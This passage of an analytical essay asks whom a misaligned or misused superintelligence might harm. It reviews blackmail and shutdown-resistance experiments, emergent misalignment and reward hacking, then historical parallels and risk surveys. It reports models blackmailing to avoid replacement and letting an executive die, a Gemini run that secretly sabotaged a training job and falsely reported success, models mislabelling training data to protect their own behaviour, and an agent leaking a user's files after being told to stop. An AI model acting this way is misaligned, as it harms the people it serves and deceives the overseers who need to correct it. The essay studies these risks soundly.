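| What the model faced | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and goal conflict | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
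| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Gemma faced only the goal conflict, it mentioned the affair as possible leverage in 90 per cent of its responses but never used it. That looks more like a tactic than spite, since a spiteful model would not have needed a deadline to blackmail Johnson. The sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, found that a more capable model, DeepSeek Chat, blackmailed him in 24 per cent of runs when it faced only the threat.

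Anthropic also tried a lethal version, in which the executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models let him die. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". The models had no use for the executive alive, so the result supports the view that an AI would remove people who are in its way, but not the view that it would keep them in misery.

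These tests do not compare builders with anyone else. Johnson worked for a company that used the AI but had not trained it. An earlier version, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, replaced him with an engineer, but that engineer was responsible only for carrying out the model's replacement. In both versions, the person in charge of the shutdown also had a damaging secret, so a model trying to avoid shutdown had an obvious target. A test of whether models single out their builders would need several possible victims with equal power over the model, only one of whom had trained it.

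### How much the scenario prompted the answer

The researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. Nolan reports that they expected real workplaces to offer more alternatives, which would make a model more likely to raise its concerns or find another solution. They had not seen agentic misalignment in real use.

Critics thought the artificial scenarios undermined the results. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the company would not want Claude to blackmail people even in an unrealistic scenario, as the blogger Zvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Zvi agrees but worries that an AI might notice that a scenario is unrealistic and behave as it thinks the test requires.

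According to VentureBeat, Claude blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it thought it was being evaluated. The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. Claude might have been more likely to conclude that the situation was real when it was already inclined to blackmail him.

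*From 8B to Frontier* varied the instructions instead. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 24 percentage points lower when the instructions said a compliance team would review its actions than when they said no human would see them. The model may behave worse when it expects not to be caught, or it may only have taken the mention of a compliance team as a hint to behave well.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, caused great excitement by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then realised from video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI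 Security Institute, think AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes and on language that attributes human motives to models. They want better experimental controls because they take the risks seriously.

In controls for the blackmail study, the researchers removed the threat and the goal conflict separately. But emails revealing both an imminent shutdown and a secret affair are a strong prompt in themselves, and small changes of wording had large effects. In the replication, three lines telling the model to use personal information and not to hold back raised Ministral's blackmail rate from 18 to 68 per cent. Instructions not to harm anyone reduced it to 8 per cent. In Anthropic's study, similar instructions reduced a 96 per cent rate to 37 per cent.

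One explanation is that the models were repeating something people do. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that language models learn the whole range of human bargaining, including ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps. They place blackmail at the extreme end of that range and argue that a model is likely to produce it when it has secret information, few options and a lot to lose, even without malice or alien goals.

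This explanation makes the results less sinister but not much safer, because an executive blackmailed by a model faces the same threat whether or not the model is imitating a blackmailer. It does weaken the case that models are hostile to the people who run them, since the same bargaining habits would apply to anyone who had something a model needed.

### How later models behave

By May 2026, some developers' models had almost stopped blackmailing people in this scenario. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models, usually 100 times in each condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 never blackmailed Johnson, nor did GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 did so at most 1 per cent of the time. Other developers' models did much worse, and results on one kind of harm were a poor guide to results on another:

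| Model | Blackmail | Leaking secrets | Letting the executive die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 98% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |

The perfect scores are hard to interpret because models can recognize that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, but it also identified the scenario as a test. In a report quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had withheld full results from these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 the year before. That model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what it would do in a real emergency. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the evaluation, but Haiku's own score is weaker evidence than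 it appears of how the model would act outside a test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the improvement, concludes that the Claude 4 models misbehaved mainly because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

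Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced its misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people who faced dilemmas of their own, worked equally well. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

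Training on advice columns and short stories would be unlikely to remove a settled wish to harm executives, so the results fit better with a model that lacked a clear idea of how to behave than with one that held a grudge. But training can also hide a problem. Training on scenarios resembling the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the model's behaviour in other audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

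### Conflicts with an AI laboratory

A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), put models in conflict with AI developers. It used a fictional project at Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent. The team planned to remove some of a model's internal representations related to introspection. Gemini had objected twice, and the project lead, Maya, had responded by restricting its posts in the team's discussions.

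In one run, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it. Instead, it put a file of zeros where the training program would find it, so that the job appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when Maya asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of those. Many other models also interfered without permission, but they nearly always told the team.

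This scenario contains most of what the retaliation argument requires. The builders were altering a mind over the AI's objections, and one of them had silenced it. Yet in the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini sabotaged the experiment and left Maya alone. One run is weak evidence, and the study was not designed to measure revenge, but the run does show that an AI can oppose its builders' plans without wishing to hurt the builders.

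In labelling experiments, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had obeyed its operator, in cases where it had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time when told that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, and 16.7 per cent of the time when told that "compliant" labels would be. Claude models were apparently willing to mislead their developer's training process to protect behaviour they approved of. All the refusals came from a Claude model, so the cases may have prompted this behaviour more in Claude judges than in others.

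Models also sometimes act against a user they think has done wrong. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a founder who was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. In some runs it helped him conceal the payment, but in one it passed information from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. The warning protected the investors and was not meant to make the founder suffer, but a mistaken model could seriously harm an innocent person this way.

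Real incidents have mostly harmed people outside the laboratories. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library, to try to change his mind after he rejected the agent's code. Like Johnson, he was targeted for a decision he had made, but he had nothing to do with building the AI. When AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026 and broke into other systems, the organisations they harmed were also outsiders.

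### Emergent misalignment

Models can also become hostile without a conflict. In work published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly at one narrow task can make it behave badly at unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the original experiment, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code said that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen.

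*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. None of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned before the fine-tuning, and 40.7 per cent were afterwards. This comparison shows that the fine-tuning caused the change, but not which feature of the data was responsible.

Models can learn to misbehave from training data that isn't harmful. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on over a thousand examples of a model gaming the scoring of small tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The trained models went on to exploit new scoring systems and, in some cases, to misbehave more widely.

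An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, all reduced the misalignment. Inoculation prompting is the most revealing of the three because the model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer implies that it is the sort of AI that breaks rules. However, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone without becoming severely misaligned.

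Later work suggests that narrow training brings out tendencies a model already has. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies widely from question to question. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after narrow training from the original model's internal activity as it read them. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for training prompts and test questions, which may be why training on code affects answers about politics.

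The change can be partly reversed. In the experiment with Llama, the researchers took an internal pattern associated with honesty from the original model and used it to steer the misaligned one. The misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method.

Hostile text is weak evidence of a hostile goal. An agent with a goal takes steps towards it, tries another way when the first one fails, and gives up other things to achieve it. A model that recommends enslaving humanity in one reply and gives sensible advice in the next has done none of this. Experiments in which models attempted blackmail are stronger evidence, since the models planned and acted, but their plans depended heavily on the deadline and the wording of the instructions.

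These results still matter for the retaliation argument because they show that an AI can become hostile through training without anyone having mistreated it, and that its developers may not expect it. But the reported hostility, such as calls for all humans to be enslaved, is directed at humans in general or at the user, not at the AI's engineers in particular.

### The sign error of 2019

The closest recorded case to Tomasik's SignFlip is a sign error that OpenAI researchers made while training GPT-2. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes the error. The researchers were training the model to continue text in ways that people rated highly, using a reward based on those ratings and a penalty for drifting too far from natural language.

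While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained towards the lowest ratings while still writing natural language. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent.

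The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when the training had finished. The raters had presumably been reading the output all night, but they had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any rater could halt a training run that was going wrong.

A reversed reward generally makes a system incompetent, but GPT-2 had already learned to write before the faulty training began, so the error changed only what it wrote about. Today's models also learn most of their skills before developers train them on human preferences, so a similar mistake could leave those skills intact.

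The model produced what raters had been instructed to score lowest, not what people fear most. That fits Yudkowsky's proposal to leave outcomes worse than death out of an AI's goals.

Bad data can have much the same effect as a reversed sign. Many developers use a reward model, a separate system that scores the main model's answers during training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers with harmful preferences, all from one domain, inverted its preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model that the reward model was built from. Such a reward model could do harm only if a developer used it in training, and simple checks on known examples should reveal an inversion this broad.

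### Tests for spite

None of these experiments directly measures spite. A simple test would let a model choose between an option that gives it and another player 5 points each and one that gives it 4 points and the other player none. A selfish model would choose the first. If the model gives the other player's points a weight of a, the first option is worth 5 + 5a and the second is worth 4, so it would choose the second only if a is below −0.2.

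Experiments on altruism don't settle the matter, because a model that declines to help may be selfish rather than malicious. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) gave 24 models a series of choices between an altruistic option and an alternative. On average they chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time, ranging from 47.9 per cent for Mistral Nemo to 85.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

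The same study shows why researchers cannot just ask models how altruistic they are. The models' ratings of their own altruism averaged 77.5 per cent of the maximum, noticeably higher than their behaviour would suggest, and models that rated themselves highly were not reliably more altruistic. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how people, Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models rated the motives in a scenario, and found that the models gave malice too little weight. A questionnaire would therefore probably understate any spite a model had.

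The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked towards better measurements for several years. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) set out to evaluate how models behave across many kinds of cooperation problem, with negotiation and conflict resolution in mind. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposes identifying the properties that would make an AI more likely to contribute to an s-risk, then designing tests for them and running the tests on current systems. The agenda mainly concerns suffering that AIs create deliberately in conflicts with one another. Such a test might reveal that a model is vindictive towards rival AIs. To reveal much about how the model would treat its builders, the test would also need human opponents, including some whom the model knew to be its developers.

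### From current models to far more capable ones

A model that passes every test may still fail on rare occasions. If a model blackmailed someone in one of every 1,000 runs of a test scenario, 100 runs would include no blackmail about 90 per cent of the time. Ten thousand copies of that model facing the same situation would produce about ten cases. More runs would give a better estimate of the blackmail rate in that scenario, but not in situations that nobody has thought to test.

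Newer models blackmailed less often than their predecessors in some cases and more often in others. In the 2026 tests, GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 91 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 1 per cent, while the rate for successive DeepSeek models rose from 72 to 99 per cent. These differences probably come more from how each company trained its models than from how capable the models were. To predict how a much more powerful system will behave, one would therefore have to know how its developers will train it.

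More capable systems will probably be better at recognising tests. A misaligned system could then behave well until it had real power, and a well-behaved one could act badly in a test because it knew the scenario was fictional. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the models did not mention being tested, but they accept that the models may still have suspected it. They also searched deliberately for failures, so their rates do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

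The models in these experiments could send an email, alter a file or cancel an alarm. None could hold a person captive for years, and no scenario gave them a reason to. A system that could do so would have choices that these tests did not include, and its goals might come from longer and quite different training.

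## Who else might suffer: lessons from factory farming and tyranny

Experiments on today's models cannot show whom a far more powerful AI would hurt, so people who try to predict the victims often argue from history. They look for cases in which one group had almost complete power over another and ask who suffered and why.

### Factory farming

Farmers keep hens in crowded sheds because shoppers want cheap eggs, not because they hate hens. Modern technology allows them to raise huge numbers of birds indoors. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay mainly about human atrocities, estimates that factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year. That is at least 25 for every living person. Baumann's figure of tens of billions is lower, perhaps because he counted fewer fish and shrimp.

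In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical parallels to the dangers of superintelligence, Miller argues that competition keeps factory farming in place. A farm that treats its animals better has higher costs, so crueller rivals can undercut it. Governments hesitate to set strict standards because their own farmers might lose business to foreign ones. Even small savings can be enough to keep a cruel practice going. Shrimp farmers routinely injure breeding females to make them produce more eggs, often without stunning them first, although stunning would cost only slightly more.

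Most shoppers care about animals to some extent, but Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that this concern is too weak to outweigh the benefits of eating meat. He hopes technology will make it cheaper to treat animals well. Suppose a shopper would pay up to 20 cents extra for eggs from well-kept hens. If those eggs cost 50 cents more, she buys the cheaper ones, but if better technology cuts the difference to 10 cents, she switches. One reader replied that technology had also made factory farming possible and could create similar temptations in future.

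An AI that cared slightly about people would be in the shopper's position. Workers can respond to bad treatment by striking and citizens by voting, but people might be as unable as hens to penalize an AI for treating them badly.

Builders can at first switch a system off, retrain it or refuse to work on it, and while they have that power they are more like the farmer than the hen. They become like the hen only once they have lost control of the AI, and by then everyone else will have lost control too. Their earlier power would no longer protect them, but it would not make them more useful to the AI than other people.

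People farm animals that are useful and easy to keep as well as powerless. Sparrows are as powerless as hens, but hens lay larger eggs and breed readily in captivity. An AI with a use for people would choose them on similar grounds. Builders would have little to offer it apart from their skills, because a few thousand people could not supply much labour or many experimental subjects. Farmers shoot wolves as threats instead of farming them, and an AI might likewise kill people who could build it a rival.

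### AI aligned with flawed values

Ordinary people support factory farming, so an AI that shared their values could cause enormous suffering without being misaligned. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) argues that people who work on AI safety have overlooked this possibility. It divides the risks of large-scale suffering from AI into three categories. The table gives some of the paper's examples and adds the likely victims, which it does not list separately.

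| Category | Examples | Likely victims |
|---|---|---|
| Human misuse of AI | Surveillance and repression, autonomous weapons, more efficient factory farming | Political opponents, civilians, animals |
| Uncontrolled misaligned AI | Exploiting people as resources, inflicting suffering to make people comply, retaliation | Anyone the AI can use, wants to control or blames |
| Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values | Expanding factory farming and wild animal suffering, creating digital minds that suffer | Mostly animals and digital minds |

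The arguments that builders are especially exposed apply almost entirely to the middle row. Someone who misuses an AI might also target its builders, but an AI with flawed human values would have no particular reason to.

The word "uncontrolled" in the last row matters because an AI that had permanently fixed the values of 1700 might have preserved slavery. Leighton and Veldran therefore want developers to assess how their systems affect suffering and to keep responsible human control over them. Their categories extend well beyond s-risks, however, to include unemployment and addictive products, which are far less severe, and the killing of all sentient life by an AI with benevolent goals, which would end all suffering.

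Existing rules offer animals little protection from such a future. The Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance systematically leaves out animals' interests, and that the few documents that mention animals usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem. The center worries that powerful AI could make animals' suffering more intense, longer, more widespread or harder to reverse.

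### AI systems as victims

If digital minds can suffer, they could easily outnumber all other victims. They would be useful and have no legal rights, and their owners could copy them for far less than it costs to raise a hen.

Beckers (2017), in *AAAI*, adds that a flaw that made one AI suffer would be present in every copy. The copies might also think much faster than people. If the length of an experience depends on how long it seems to last, an experiment that goes wrong for a few seconds could cause years of suffering. Beckers imagines engineers who test an AI's sense of pain with a million simulated injuries, each meant to be slightly painful, but a programming error makes the pain a thousand times stronger.

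Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. Together they live 100 million subjective years per calendar year. If all of them were miserable, it would take less than a day for their suffering to exceed the 250,000 person-years of five thousand builders held for fifty years. Even if there were a one in a thousand chance that they could feel anything, their expected suffering would reach that total in two and a half years. But either all the copies can suffer or none can, so making more of them increases how much suffering there could be without making it more likely that there is any.

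Beckers concludes that humanity should not try to build such an AI, although he is not convinced that the extreme suffering he describes is a meaningful idea. His argument needs only a small probability of enormous harm, and the same reasoning would justify equally drastic action against many other far-fetched dangers. Pascal's wager has the same weakness. He also thinks a researcher who accepts the argument may have a duty to stay in the field, because less scrupulous people will carry on anyway.

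It would be hard to tell whether an AI was suffering. A hen shows distress, and her nervous system has the same evolutionary origins as ours. A language model learns how to write about pain from human texts, so it could describe pain without feeling any. Its developer could also train it to deny pain that it did feel.

Developers have little incentive to investigate whether their AI is conscious. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, warn that a company might suppress evidence of consciousness to avoid regulation. They compare four possible futures, defined by whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. The worst, in their view, is one in which AI is conscious but society denies it, because people could then unknowingly cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Believing that AI is conscious when it isn't is also dangerous,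 because people might sacrifice the interests of humans and animals for machines that feel nothing.

Some companies have begun to take the question seriously. Anthropic appointed a model welfare officer, Kyle Fish, whom the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has interviewed on its podcast. According to *The Precautionary Principle*, an article on the moral status of AI, Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in 2025 and addressed Claude's possible moral status in its 2026 constitution. The article also mentions a 2025 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that conscious AI would exist by 2034. Most AI researchers do not study consciousness, but the survey shows that the idea of conscious AI is no longer eccentric in their field.

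Alignment research could harm digital minds. Developers deceive models in tests, change their goals and delete them, and some of this could be mistreatment if the models had interests. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* (2026) favours preventing the creation of such minds, at least in the near term, over creating them and trying to protect them afterwards. It argues that prevention would not require an outright ban and that protective measures could be a backup. Prevention would still require a way to tell which systems might be minds.

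Sceptics think AI may be unable to suffer. Fernandez and colleagues explain that biological essentialists believe only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or on particular structures in the brain. If they are right, even a trillion copies of an AI would not suffer. Fernandez and colleagues remain open to conscious AI, but they think the systems of 2024 were probably not conscious. If no AI ever is, the most numerous victims would probably be animals, and the builders would make up a larger share of the victims than if digital minds could suffer, though still a tiny one.

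### An obedient AI under a cruel or fanatical ruler

An AI that does whatever its owner wants would be cruel if its owner wanted cruelty. Althaus and Baumann drew attention to this danger in their work on malevolent people, meaning those with strong sadistic, psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative traits. In *Two sources of human misalignment*, Althaus adds ideological fanatics. Both groups may want others to suffer for its own sake, and may refuse to reconsider. An AI that served such a ruler would in effect give negative weight to the wellbeing of people he hated, and it would have precise information about their fears.

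Althaus points out that people who cared about suffering could pay a merely selfish ruler to use a slightly less efficient method that caused less of it. It would be much harder to make such a deal with a ruler who wanted the suffering.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means, including violence. The essay finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. These figures depend on some debatable choices. The list of atrocities leaves out accidental famines, and the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people but mostly before 1800. Greed would look more important as a cause if the list included them.

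Fanatics need not be sadists, because many people sincerely believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed would rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. The fanaticism essay reports a survey of 1,084 people in which some said that people should create hell if it did not exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved this. Those who held all three views made up 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

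It is easy to agree with a survey question, and many of these respondents would probably be horrified if someone offered to carry out the punishment. If the sample was spread evenly over the six countries, each had only about 180 respondents, so a figure of 12 per cent could easily be wrong by 5 points. The results still suggest that an AI could learn to favour eternal punishment from a user who was neither mad nor unusually cruel.

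In the past, a ruler who wanted to punish millions of people needed help from many others, who could refuse in a way that an AI built to obey would not. Miller gives the example of Polish troops whom Napoleon sent to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1802. France had told them they would be fighting criminals and mutineers. When they discovered they were there to restore slavery, some deserted or joined the other side.

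There are also reasons to expect fanatics to lose. The fanaticism essay counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together they produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output. Dogmatism also tends to hold back science, and leading AI companies are mostly American. So a fanatic would be more likely to steal a powerful AI, or seize a state that already had one, than to build one. The essay therefore recommends better information security and measures to prevent AI-enabled coups.

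### Whom such a ruler would punish

Opponents would be the most obvious victims, and a fanatic can define opponents very broadly. The Islamic State killed other Muslims for not being devout enough. Ordinary subjects can also suffer for decades without being considered enemies. Most of North Korea's 26 million people are extremely poor, and nearly half are malnourished.

Such a ruler would need the builders while the AI still required maintenance, but he might fear that they had left themselves a hidden way to take back control. Stalin executed followers of Trotsky, who had helped to lead the revolution, and Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to imaginary treason. These purges may be the best historical parallel for builders who lose a struggle over a powerful AI. But the parallel applies equally to generals and ministers, because a tyrant attacks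 possible rivals whatever their profession.

So far, the losers of such struggles in the AI industry have suffered little. Miller recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had tried to remove him then left the board. Losing a similar struggle to a tyrant with a superintelligence could be far worse.

### The debate over Bostrom's timing paper

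The danger of tyranny also came up in a 2026 debate about how soon to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the point of view of people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will die anyway without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds and cures ageing. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97 per cent.

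One reader objected that this left out futures worse than extinction. The reader argued that powerful people who aligned an AI to themselves could keep everyone else in servitude forever, and that history gives little reason to expect them to be kind. One reply was that servitude has no economic purpose once machines do every job better than people, so a mostly selfish ruler might let his subjects live in luxury. The objector answered that powerful people also want to dominate others. Cheap machines would remove the main motive for systems such as plantation slavery, but not hatred or the desire to punish.

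Bostrom deliberately limited his question. His model assigns only positive values to the quality of life, and he sets digital minds aside. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins with a warning that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors.

To add a worse-than-death outcome to the model, suppose that launching brings a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of 1,400 years of misery, with each miserable year k times as bad as a normal year is good. The expected value of launching is then 0.89 × 1,400 − 0.01 × 1,400 × k, or 1,246 − 14k. This is more than 40 only if k is below about 86. If the misery lasted 100,000 years, k would have to be below about 1.2. Bostrom's conclusion can therefore hold despite a small risk of misery, but not if the misery is extreme enough or lasts much longer than the good life he hopes for.

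A builder might face a higher risk of misery than everyone else, but Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch could also gain disproportionate profits and glory.

### Soldiers who turned on their employers

The parallels in Miller's collection that best support the claim about builders are his ten examples of forces that turned on the people who employed them. The Praetorian Guard, created to protect Rome's emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and later auctioned the throne. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and raised them as soldiers called Janissaries, who were supposed to have no loyalties outside the court. But the Janissaries killed Sultan Osman II. In Egypt, slave soldiers called Mamluks overthrew the dynasty that had bought and trained them.

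The Janissaries and Mamluks most resemble AI systems, because their masters trained them from boyhood to be loyal. These cases show that creating a powerful force can be especially dangerous for its creator. Pertinax had much more to fear from the Guard than a farmer in a distant province did.

But the soldiers attacked rulers because rulers controlled pay, privileges and the throne. Miller mentions no attacks on the soldiers' trainers, who would correspond to most of an AI company's engineers. The rulers generally died or lost power, and none of the ten examples describes soldiers keeping them alive to make them suffer.

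Even revenge could fall mainly on other people. The Byzantine Empire hired mercenaries called the Catalan Company, and its court later had their leader assassinated. The remaining soldiers took revenge by devastating Thrace and parts of Greece, whose inhabitants had not ordered the killing.

Miller's examples of long-lasting mass suffering include plantation slavery, forced labour in the Congo Free State, and the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps. Apart from some of the Gulag's prisoners, the victims had no part in creating the system that held them. His collection also includes creators who were killed by their creations, but few people who suffered for years under a system they had helped create.

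### The limits of hand-picked examples

To know how often hired soldiers rebel, we need to know how many comparable armies there were as well as the number of rebellions. Ten rebellions would be half of 20 armies but only one in 200 if there were 2,000. A reader of Miller's essay pointed out that he had left out the successes. Most governments are not controlled by their own guards, and most companies serve their shareholders reasonably well. Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

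Widely repeated examples may also be false. Miller describes Soviet factories that met weight-based quotas by making a few enormous, useless nails. A reader traced this to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Miller, who has a doctorate in economics, said he had heard the story many times.

A more systematic method is to start with a reference class, a group of similar past events, and count how often the outcome occurred. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects such classes for the risk of catastrophe from AI. The method makes it harder to count only the failures, but someone still has to decide which events are similar. Slave armies, new breeds of livestock and children who grow stronger than their parents all resemble AI in some way, but they suggest very different fates for its builders. One important difference from AI is that soldiers, animals and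 children have needs and desires before anyone trains them, whereas an AI gets most of its goals from training.

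## How likely such outcomes are: estimates and the case against

Estimates of the risks from superintelligence mostly come from asking people what they think, because no past event resembles its arrival closely enough to give a reliable frequency. Researchers have often asked how likely extinction is, but estimates for mass suffering are scarce and informal.

### Surveys about extinction

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

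Permanent disempowerment could mean an AI keeping everyone alive in misery, or a comfortable life under an AI that nobody could overrule. An answer of 5 per cent therefore doesn't show how much of the risk, if any, a researcher assigned to suffering. The survey also covered outcomes as bad as human extinction, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave these at least a 10 per cent chance. Those outcomes could also include mass suffering, but the answers don't separate it from death.

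Forecasters usually define a catastrophe by the number of deaths. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population died within five years, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. By that definition, an AI that kept eight billion people alive in misery would not have caused a catastrophe. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* describes an earlier forecasting tournament that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

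| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
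| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

The last row comes from Kauk, who put Grace's question to language models from 33 developers. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models were probably reproducing an average of what people have written, so the similarity of their answers adds little evidence.

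Results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard University event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, three times the researchers' mean. Attendees were probably more worried than most people, but the gap may also reflect a slightly different question and advances in AI between the two surveys. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called it low, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

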